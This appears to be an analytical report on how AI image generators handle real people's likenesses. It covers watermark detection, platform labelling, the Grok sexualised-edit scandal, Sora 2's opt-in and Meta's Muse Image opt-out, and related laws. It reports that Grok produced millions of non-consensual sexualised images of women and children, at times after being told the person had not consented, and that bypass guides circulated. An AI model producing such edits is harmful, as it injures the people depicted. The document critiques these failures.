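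OpenAI also released a public tool that checks a picture for both marks, almost 14 months after it began allowing realistic images of public figures. If the tool finds a mark, the picture very probably came from OpenAI. If it finds none, OpenAI draws no conclusion, because the marks may have disappeared or another company's model may have made the picture. The tool partly solves a problem that Chomnalez and Rubinson had raised about Google's images, namely that viewers may not have access to a SynthID detector. But viewers still have to suspect a picture and choose to check it.

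Labels on social media could reach viewers who don't suspect that an image or video is AI-generated. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested such labels on 21 September 2026. They used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, 15 of which carried machine-readable marks, and uploaded the files to four platforms. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59% and X 41%.

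Instagram and X labelled the image from ChatGPT, but TikTok didn't. The file contained valid C2PA metadata, which TikTok says it checks, so the fault was TikTok's. The researchers also downloaded copies of the posts where they could. Most of the original metadata was gone, but OpenAI's and Google's verification tools still found their own signals, so a careful viewer could have identified the picture even though TikTok didn't label it. The test used only one image from each tool, so another ChatGPT picture might have produced a different result.

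Labels were rarer on the posts where they would have been most useful. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 400 posts found with keywords such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and identified 43 deepfakes. The platforms put an AI label on 14 of them (33%). The researchers used the EU's broad definition of a deepfake, which includes realistic pictures of invented people and events. They couldn't tell which company's model had made each one, and they counted only posts with clear signs of AI, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

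Even a correct label may not undo the effect of a fake. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite some research in which labels helped people recognise AI content, and other research in which they made people more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label. If platforms label only a third of the deepfakes on sensitive subjects, some viewers may assume the unlabelled ones are real.

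## Grok: few restrictions in 2024, new ones in 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI tightened its rules on pictures of people over time, whereas OpenAI and Google began with strict rules and later relaxed them. From August 2024, xAI's chatbot Grok generated images of politicians and celebrities with few limits. xAI added its most important restrictions only in January 2026, after users had Grok turn photos of real women and children into sexualised images on the social network X. Few of these images showed public figures, so a ban like OpenAI's on depicting public figures would have prevented little of the harm.

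### Few limits by design

In mid-August 2024 xAI added an image generator to Grok for paying users of X, which Musk also owned. The generator ran on FLUX.1, a model from the German start-up Black Forest Labs. ChatGPT refused to draw the candidates in that year's presidential election, but Grok made realistic pictures of them when CNN tested it. With the vote less than three months away, critics worried mainly about deceptive pictures of candidates.

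Musk called Grok "the most fun AI in the world". *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes an earlier promise from xAI that the chatbot would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". This is more a sales pitch than an argument, whereas Jang at least weighed the value of a joke against the harm it might do. In practice, though, what Grok allowed for public figures in 2024 was close to what OpenAI allowed from March 2025.

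xAI's other safeguards seem to have been much weaker than OpenAI's. The state of Virginia, which later sued, points to the standing instructions that xAI had published for Grok. They told the chatbot to "assume good intent" and not to take words such as "teenage" or "girl" as proof that someone was under age. Assuming good intent is reasonable when a user wants a cartoon of a senator. It is a poor rule for editing a stranger's photo, because the user's intentions don't show whether the stranger has agreed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

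### Photo editing in public

According to Virginia's lawsuit, xAI made image generation and editing available to all Grok users in December 2025. Users could also ask Grok's public account on X to alter a photo that somebody else had posted, and the account published the result publicly, so they didn't need to find a special program or an audience.

In late December, users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photos or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) traces the surge in requests to 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. From that day to 8 January, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Unlike Musk, most of the people in the later pictures had not chosen to appear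 in them. They included actresses, musicians, influencers and ordinary users of X. On 5 January, one woman demanded that a sexualised picture of her be deleted immediately, writing that she had never given permission.

X benefited from the attention, at least briefly. On 6 January its head of product said engagement was the highest in the company's history, but did not mention the images.

### Three estimates of the scale

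Three groups estimated how many of the pictures were sexual. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates technology platforms, published the first estimate on 5 January in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), after analysing over 20,000 of Grok's images and 50,000 user requests. For The New York Times, Conger and colleagues used two AI models to examine 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and journalists checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January.

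| Estimate | What it counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | People in minimal attire | 53% | None given |
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of children | 0.5% | 23,000 |

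The Center for Countering Digital Hate's total is higher partly because it included men and children. Its definition was also broad and covered any image of a person in underwear or swimwear. Images counted regardless of consent or whether they began as real photos, so the 3 million probably include some invented people and some users who edited pictures of themselves. Even so, in all three estimates, a large share of what Grok was posting was sexual or close to it.

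The figure for children is based on 101 images in the sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* puts the total used in the group's extrapolation at 4.6 million images. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and errors in judging age or content could widen it. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which overstates the evidence because 23,000 is a central estimate and the group's definition may include images that don't meet the legal one. AI Forensics found people who looked 18 or younger in 2% of images, but that count included non-sexual images.

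Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the pictures of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, people could open the image through its direct URL.

### Who could ask, then what they could ask for

In early January, a post from Grok's account admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). It is unclear whether xAI's staff or the chatbot wrote the post.

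X imposed the first real restriction on 8 January, when it limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell considerably. But people who paid could still ask for the same pictures, and Virginia argues that the change "simply made that generation profitable". Paying users are easier to identify, which may have deterred some of them, but this didn't protect people from users who weren't deterred.

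About a week later X went further and said nobody could use the account to make images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that under the new policy Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this was illegal.

Conger and colleagues found that after the block, Grok's public account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The block didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. When Reuters reporters tried the chatbot with photos of themselves and colleagues later in January, it still sexualised most of them, sometimes after the reporters had said that the person didn't consent.

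In June, Grok's website still hosted dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and of an American elected official, according to a WIRED investigation described in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). People were also openly sharing guides to bypassing the restrictions. These findings don't show how often the safeguards failed, because the number of attempts they blocked is unknown. In November, Virginia and Oregon alleged that Grok could still make sexual deepfakes and advised users on how to evade its limits.

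xAI, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, disputes that it was careless. It says that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place on X or in Grok, and that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. That describes people who trick a working filter. It fits the later workarounds better than the first days of January, when users got millions of sexualised pictures by asking for them in plain words.

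### Governments respond

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, announcing temporary bans on Grok in January. Malaysia restored access later that month, and Indonesia restored it conditionally in early February. A national block puts immediate pressure on a company, but it also cuts off everyone who uses the chatbot for other things, and it doesn't remove pictures already circulating.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal images and removed them quickly, as the Online Safety Act requires. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to block the service. When X announced its new measures in mid-January, Ofcom (2026) welcomed them but continued the investigation.

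The Act mostly does not cover the image generator itself. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act covers services on which users share material with one another, search services and services that publish pornography. An image that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet is usually outside the Act unless it is pornographic. Ofcom could therefore investigate what happened on X but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation into X and xAI the same month. It is examining how they used personal data and whether they had built in suitable safeguards, so it can investigate the generator as well.

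Ofcom's case was still open on 14 October, according to that day's update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The regulator had narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed a separate weakness in its age checks for pornography. It had not yet issued a provisional finding against X, but it planned another update before the end of the year.

The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January and had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle published her analysis. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X had filed three annual risk reports. None assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of X or closely enough connected to it. If the Commission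 disagrees, a platform could leave its riskiest feature out of its risk assessment by treating it as a separate product.

In the United States, California's attorney general announced an investigation in January, and Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that the states accuse SpaceX of removing common safeguards to win users and then lying about the protections it had. They sued under consumer protection laws, which lets them focus on the product's design and advertising. American law makes it hard to hold a platform liable for what its users post. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, and both states want the company to give up profits it made illegally. The suits draw heavily on press investigations, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

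### xAI sues its users

xAI has also gone to court to argue that users are responsible. On 14 July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man who had been arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. It alleged that he had uploaded ordinary photos of adults and children and tried to make sexual deepfakes from them. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes the suit as apparently the first by an AI company against a user over its own system's output. In August xAI sued an Arkansas photographer, whom it accused of making sexual images of minors from his clients' pictures. gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026) reports that the company holds him fully responsible.

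People who say Grok harmed them argue the opposite. A claim before the High Court in London tests whether the developer is liable. Chen (2026) reports in *Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM* that a fourth plaintiff joined a suit against xAI in August, alleging that someone had used Grok to make abuse images from her childhood photos.

A user who deliberately makes such a picture is plainly to blame, but that doesn't settle whether xAI should have made it so easy. The company's own figures show more than a few clever offenders. Geo News' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes xAI's complaint as counting 52,222 suspended accounts and 73,604 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in 2026, leading to at least 244 arrests. These figures show real enforcement, but they also show that xAI often acted after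 someone had tried to abuse the tool, and they don't show how many attempts succeeded.

### Whom the laws bind

Several new laws now impose some of the restrictions that used to depend on company policy. Some restrict the company that makes the generator, some the platform where people share pictures, and some the user.

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, including a realistic AI fake. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and try to remove identical copies. But the Act doesn't require image generators to refuse any prompts, and victims have to find an image before requesting its removal. In early January, Grok posted an average of almost a million images of all kinds every 48 hours.

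Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that companies may not offer a system in the EU unless it has adequate safeguards against such output. The rule therefore applies to general chatbots such as Grok as well as to apps built for undressing people. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban also covers using such systems, but the Act mostly exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A separate EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to make it a crime to create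 and publish sexual deepfakes.

The UK has concentrated on the user. Sharing an intimate image without consent, whether real or artificial, was already illegal, and since 6 February 2026 it has also been a crime to create or request one. The new offences cover images that never leave the Grok app, which the Online Safety Act generally doesn't, but the user, not xAI, risks prosecution. In January the government also confirmed plans to ban nudification tools. Burton notes in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X* that it was unclear whether the ban would cover tools with many other uses, such as Grok.

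| Law | Image generator | Platform | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | No duty to refuse | Must remove reported images within 48 hours | May not publish them |
| EU AI Act, ban on sexual deepfakes | Must have safeguards | Only if it offers or uses such a system | Mostly exempt if use is personal |
| EU AI Act, labelling | Must mark output in machine-readable form | No general duty | Must disclose deepfakes if use is professional |
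| EU Digital Services Act | Only as part of a platform | Must assess and reduce risks, if very large | No duty |
| UK Online Safety Act, safety duties | Only in some cases, such as pornography | Must assess risks and remove illegal images | No duty |
| UK offences on intimate images | No duty to refuse | No removal duty of their own | May not create, request or share them |

The EU's marking rule took effect for older systems on the same day as the ban, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The Online Safety Act has no general marking rule, though such marks do little for victims of sexual deepfakes.

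Many of January's pictures may also fall outside the strictest laws. The American and EU rules cover nudity and explicit sexual activity, so they don't clearly apply to an edit that puts a colleague in a bikini. British law is broader and can cover a picture of someone in underwear. X's own January rule named bikinis, so it went further on that point than the new EU ban.

Enforcement is another problem. The day after the EU ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, though one day is too short to judge a law. Vergnolle's complaint about the older rules has stronger support, since the Commission had been investigating X for ten months. She asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce the ones it has. The new ban extends the rules to generators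 that aren't part of any large platform, but it will have the same weakness if cases take this long. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

### Which restriction would have helped?

AI Forensics found public figures in only 6% of the images it analysed, and about a third of those were political figures. Some of the other images showed invented people or nobody, so private people made up less than 94%. The group didn't report the share of public figures among sexualised images. Still, the 6% figure is strong evidence that famous people were a small minority of those depicted. A filter on names would have missed nearly all the rest, and probably many of the famous people too, because users could point Grok at a photo without naming anyone.

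Public figures were also harmed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample included well-known singers, actresses and politicians, and 6% of 4.6 million images would be about 276,000. A system that recognised their faces in photos could have protected some of them, but not ordinary users.

OpenAI's rule of June 2022, which blocked every upload with a realistic face, would have prevented most of these edits if xAI had applied it to photos on X. But it would also have blocked edits to hairstyles and family photos, which were the reason OpenAI dropped the rule. xAI could instead have refused only sexual edits of photos of real people. A filter for this has to recognise a photo and a sexual result, but it doesn't have to identify the person. Since it can't check consent, it would sometimes refuse users who wanted such a picture of themselves, but that seems a small loss compared with the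 harm these edits caused.

xAI could also have stopped Grok's account from publishing edits of other people's photos. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the hard part of political deception is reaching an audience, and Grok gave every abuser one automatically. Experts on online harassment told Conger and colleagues that the public nature and the scale of the images set this case apart from earlier deepfake tools. Private editing would still have allowed abuse, as the app did after January, but strangers would have seen fewer of the pictures and fewer users would have copied the idea.

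## Sora 2 and Meta's Muse Image: permission before or objection after

OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 and Meta's image generator Muse Image both let users put other people into invented scenes, but with opposite defaults. From September 2025, Sora 2 was supposed to block depictions of any living person who hadn't given permission. In July 2026, Muse Image let users depict any adult with a public Instagram account unless that person had objected. OpenAI kept its rule, with some failures and exceptions, until it closed the Sora app in April 2026. Meta withdrew its feature after three days.

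### A recording as permission

OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025, at first by invitation only. Users could make realistic videos with sound and share them on a public feed. To appear in a video, they first recorded themselves from several angles and spoke aloud, as Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) describes. OpenAI called this recording a cameo and later a character. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised users that they alone would decide who could use their cameo and that they could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete every video they appeared in, including other users' unpublished drafts.

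Sora 2 was not meant to depict other living people. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the app didn't support making videos of public figures from text, blocked real people who hadn't recorded a cameo, and restricted uploads of realistic photos of people. These rules were much stricter than those for ChatGPT, which had been drawing public figures without their permission since March. OpenAI said it had tightened its policies because Sora's output was more realistic than its image generator's and added motion and sound.

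The opt-in rule was fairly easy to enforce for people who weren't famous, because uploads were restricted and a cameo was almost the only way to get them into a video. Celebrities were harder to protect because the model might depict them from a name alone. To enforce an opt-in rule for them, software has to recognise every famous person who hasn't given permission, rather than just those who have opted out.

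OpenAI published test results for six categories of content, two of which cover sexual material, one with a person's likeness and one without. The filters missed 1.6% of unsafe videos and wrongly blocked 2.4% of harmless ones when a likeness was involved, compared with 4.0% and 3.8% when it was not. The extra safeguards for real people seem to have worked without causing more refusals. However, none of the six categories measured how often a person could appear without permission.

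### Bryan Cranston's likeness

Sora 2 users managed to generate the voice and likeness of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, without his consent. Cranston told SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, and on 20 October 2025 the two issued a joint statement with OpenAI, two large talent agencies and an agents' association. In the statement (SAG-AFTRA, 2025), OpenAI expressed regret for the "unintentional generations", said it had strengthened its safeguards and promised to respond quickly to complaints.

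The system card had included the opt-in for living people on launch day, although some coverage, such as Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025), presented it as a new policy. OpenAI had promised to require consent, but its filters couldn't reliably enforce that rule. The statement omits how users got past the filters, how many videos of Cranston they made and what OpenAI changed, so outsiders can't tell how much better the new safeguards were.

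Unlike most people, Cranston also had the backing of a union and an agency whose support OpenAI wanted, and his face is so well known that somebody was likely to notice the videos.

### Martin Luther King Jr. and the rights of the dead

Sora treated dead celebrities differently, letting users make videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Malcolm X and many others without asking permission. The system card doesn't mention this exception, and its ban on generating public figures doesn't distinguish between the living and the dead.

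Some of the videos were harmless nonsense. In one, the children's television presenter Fred Rogers welcomed the rapper Tupac Shakur to his neighbourhood. Others showed Martin Luther King Jr. making racist remarks, stealing from a grocery store or speeding away from the police. His daughter Bernice King objected to the "demeaning, disjointed" use of his image, Fortune reported. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of him.

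These complaints had little to do with deception. Zelda Williams objected to strangers using her father as a puppet, and nobody who sent her a new video of him expected her to believe it was real. A label or watermark would therefore not have helped her.

On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that OpenAI had paused all depictions of King while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting such figures but let estates and authorised representatives ask it not to use a likeness. TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* points out that OpenAI acted only after the estate complained.

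OpenAI required living people to opt in before Sora 2 could depict them, but the dead could be depicted unless someone opted out for them. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a law review article, notes that OpenAI kept allowing dead celebrities after it tightened the rules for living ones. The opt-out protects a dead person whose estate has lawyers, but not one whose family doesn't know about the app or who has no family left. It also gives estates a lot of power over history. When OpenAI paused depictions of King, it went back to a blanket refusal for this one man. The pause stopped the racist videos, but it also stopped a teacher from showing a class how King might have appeared at an event that nobody filmed.

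### Uploads return, and Sora closes

On 23 March 2026 OpenAI began letting Sora users turn photos of family and friends into videos if they declared that the people pictured had consented. It applied stricter filters to these videos than to cameos, and even stricter ones if a photo showed a child or someone who looked young. OpenAI said that it was continuing to strengthen its safeguards but gave no figures. In 2022 it had also accepted the word of DALL·E 2 users in place of permission from the person in the photo.

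The change had little time to cause problems, because OpenAI announced a day later that it was closing Sora. The service had "raised alarms in Hollywood and elsewhere", according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). The website and app closed on 26 April, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the developer version.

In Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), a spokesperson mentions growing demand for computing power and says that the Sora researchers would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. OpenAI did not blame disputes over likenesses, so the closure is poor evidence that asking for permission doesn't work. Sora was very popular at first, with a million downloads in under five days according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), so the opt-in evidently didn't put people off trying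 it.

### Three days of tagging on Instagram

Meta released Muse Image, the first image model from its Superintelligence Labs, on 7 July 2026. It replaced models from outside suppliers such as Midjourney. Users of the Meta AI app could type an @ and an Instagram account's name, and the model would use that account's public photos to put the person in a new picture. According to Tubefilter's *Meta's latest feature uses Instagram content for AI fodder* (2026), Meta suggested using the feature for event invitations and "a collaborative creative concept".

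The setting that allowed this was on by default for public accounts, as MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026) explained the next day. Meta excluded private accounts and those of users under 18. Other users could turn the setting off or make their account private, but Meta didn't notify them when someone used their photos. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* mentions a woman who didn't know a colleague had used her face until someone told her.

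The opt-out also had gaps. Fstoppers' *Meta Just Made Your Public Instagram Photos Fair Game for AI* warned photographers that the opt-out covered only future posts, so they would have to delete older photos to protect them. It also noted that public photos often include other people, some of them children. A child in the background of someone's wedding photo cannot opt out, even if Meta excludes children's own accounts. The law firm CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether Meta would delete pictures that users had already made of someone who then opted out.

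Objections came quickly. On 8 July, Creative Artists Agency (CAA), which had signed the Cranston statement, called for "clear, documented consent" (Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). The next day SAG-AFTRA told its members and all other Instagram users to opt out and posted instructions for doing so. Public Citizen, a consumer group, accused Meta of choosing "the creepiest possible path". Meta replied that the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. Alexandr Wang, who ran Meta's Superintelligence Labs, told Axios that the company was "being thoughtful" about what to do next (*Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*).

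On the afternoon of 10 July, Meta announced that the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available. It cited feedback but did not say how many people had used the feature, opted out or complained. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey report in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that SAG-AFTRA called the withdrawal "the responsible thing to do".

Meta withdrew only part of Muse Image. Quartz reported that it still worked in the Meta AI app and on WhatsApp, and that its filters remained on Instagram. In *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), Meta still invited users to edit existing photos and combine several into one picture. Someone who wanted a picture of a stranger could presumably save a photo from Instagram and upload it, unless Meta's other safeguards stopped them. The extra minute this takes compared with tagging may deter people acting on a whim, but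 it won't stop anyone with a grudge.

### Why did Meta's opt-out fail when ChatGPT's survived?

ChatGPT's opt-out for public figures had been in place for more than a year by then. Individual critics had objected to it in 2025, but it doesn't seem to have faced a comparable campaign from unions and agencies. The defaults differed as follows:

| Product | Before anyone acts | Who has to act | Can that person see the results? |
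|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2, living people | Blocked | The person, by recording a cameo | Yes, including drafts |
| Sora 2, dead celebrities | Allowed | The estate, by objecting | Only if someone shares them |
| ChatGPT images, public figures | Allowed | The public figure, by opting out | Only if someone shares them |
| Muse Image, tagged adults | Allowed | The account holder, by changing a setting | Only if someone shares them |

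One explanation is that Meta's feature affected private people. ChatGPT could draw only well-known people from their names, whereas anyone with a public Instagram account could appear in a Muse picture, which gave millions of users a personal reason to care. However, ChatGPT users could also upload a photo of a neighbour, and OpenAI had no way to check that the neighbour had agreed. The difference was in the companies' stated policies, since OpenAI required consent for such a photo, while Meta openly treated silence as permission.

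Where the photos came from probably mattered more. People had posted them for friends or followers, and the company they had trusted with them was now offering them to strangers to make images from. CMS observes that the technology "was not particularly novel". It describes the objection as one to training the model on people's photos, but tagging used the photos as references for a particular picture. ChatGPT had also learned film stars' faces from photographs, but nobody could identify which ones.

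Google's personalised image feature in Gemini also uses photos of people without asking them, but the photos come from the user's own Google Photos library. Google extended the feature to free users in the United States eight days before Meta launched Muse Image and didn't have to withdraw it. This suggests that people mind much less when the photos come from the user's own collection than from the account of the person depicted. However, the cases also differ in that a user's library mostly contains people the user has met.

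The lack of notification can't explain the difference by itself, because ChatGPT doesn't notify the people it draws either. But it looked worse at Meta, which knew which account a user had tagged and could easily have alerted the owner, as Instagram already does for likes and comments. OpenAI usually has no way to contact a politician whom somebody has put in a cartoon.

The talent agencies and the union had gained experience since March 2025. They had joined forces over Sora in October 2025 and obtained a public commitment to opt-in from OpenAI. When Muse Image appeared, CAA responded within a day. Meta may also have been more vulnerable to them than OpenAI was, because actors and other celebrities help bring people to Instagram, whereas ChatGPT doesn't need them to have accounts. Many celebrities also have large audiences there, and Hannah Einbinder, a star of the television series *Hacks*,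 used Instagram to tell people to turn the feature off.

The setting also made protest easier because campaigners could ask people to turn it off immediately, and anyone who read a post explaining how to do so also learned that it was on. By contrast, ChatGPT's opt-out form was hard to find at first and concerned only people who were already famous.

There is less direct evidence that memories of Grok played a part. Six months earlier, Grok's users had turned photos of ordinary women into sexualised pictures on a huge scale. DIGIT mentioned the British investigation of X in its report on Muse Image. Women's Agenda predicted in *Instagram's creepy new feature can take your content for AI manipulation* that the vast majority of misused accounts would belong to women and girls. It cited figures on deepfakes already online, which are overwhelmingly pornographic, although Meta said that it blocked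 sexual images. SAG-AFTRA wrote that the dangers of replicas made without consent were "well known to all", which may refer to Grok, Sora or both. The Grok scandal probably made people less willing to believe a company's promise that its filters would work.

Finally, Meta lost very little by removing tagging, which was one feature of a new product. The rest of Muse Image kept working without it. If OpenAI had given up its opt-out in 2025, it would have had to go back to refusing images of nearly all public figures, because few politicians would agree to appear in other people's jokes.

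There are too few cases to tell how much each factor contributed. The best-supported explanation is that Meta took the photos from people's own accounts just after well-organised groups had won a similar dispute.

### The case for each default

The main argument for an opt-in is that failing to object isn't consent, especially when people have never heard of the product. An opt-in also lets people set terms. CAA wants artists to be able to restrict how others use their likeness, monitor that use and prevent false endorsements. Sora's cameos offered some of this control by letting people delete videos of themselves and limit who could make them. A company can hardly offer the same control to people it has never contacted.

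Asking permission first would also have been easy for the uses that Meta advertised. People who design a party invitation together usually know each other, and one of them could approve a request on Instagram in a few seconds. Meta could have made the feature opt-in with little loss to these users.

Few people ever change a default setting. Supporters of an opt-out can argue that an opt-in would therefore leave out most people who wouldn't mind appearing in a friend's picture, because they would never get round to switching the feature on. But the same inertia keeps people enrolled under an opt-out who would object if they knew. A low rate of opting in or out therefore doesn't show whether people approve.

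The stronger argument against requiring permission is that it harms satire and news. Sora's rules barred satire of living politicians from the start, unless they had opted in. Requiring permission would also restrict news illustration, since a company director won't approve a picture for a story about a bribery trial.

A company could choose different defaults for different people. Private individuals are rarely the subject of satire or news, so requiring their permission would restrict little of either, and it would protect the people least likely to hear about an opt-out. For politicians, the company could require permission only for realistic pictures. It would still have to decide who counts as a public figure, which OpenAI had hoped to avoid when it adopted the opt-out.

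### The NO FAKES Act

American legislators have been trying to write a similar compromise into law. The NO FAKES Act, sponsored by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat Chris Coons, would give everyone a federal right over their voice and visual likeness. According to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, published by Blackburn's office, people and companies would be liable for distributing a digital replica without the depicted person's permission. Platforms would be liable for hosting a replica they knew the person hadn't authorised. The bill excludes some replicas that the First Amendment protects as free speech.

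According to this summary, liability depends on distributing or hosting a replica. The bill therefore doesn't clearly require permission before an image generator depicts someone, and a picture that never leaves a user's phone might not be covered.

Supporters of the NO FAKES Act include Hollywood, the recording industry and large technology companies, according to S&P Global. OpenAI endorsed it in the Cranston statement, while ChatGPT was still generating images of public figures who hadn't agreed. The sponsors also argue that ordinary people need the act. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, cites a Baltimore high school athletic director who faced charges over an AI-generated recording in which the principal seemed to make racist comments.

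The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group, opposes the bill. EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) objects that it would create a broad property right in people's looks, voices and general style instead of dealing with the real harms to privacy. Mullin (2026), in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, gives the example of a politician who sends a platform a notice about a parody. If the platform leaves the parody up and has misjudged the law, it may have to pay damages, but it loses almost nothing by removing a lawful joke. It therefore has good reason to delete a video before checking whether it is lawful, which gives anyone who dislikes the video what Mullin calls a "heckler's veto".

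Coons answers that the bill protects parody, satire, documentaries, biographical films and newscasts, and CyberScoop quotes him as saying it has "appropriate counter notification processes". The sponsors added a counter-notice procedure in May 2026 that lets the person who posted a video contest its removal. EFF published its articles in June, so the change evidently didn't satisfy the group. A counter-notice can restore a video, but a joke about a televised debate may no longer be timely by then.

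Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that the committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June, although members of both parties shared some of the concerns about free speech and wanted further changes. On 30 September Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

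Without a federal law, people's rights depend on where they live. California requires performers' consent for digital replicas and gives a public figure's heirs rights over that person's likeness for 70 years after death. The NO FAKES Act would leave existing state laws in place but override future ones, so states without their own rules could no longer pass stricter ones than the federal act.
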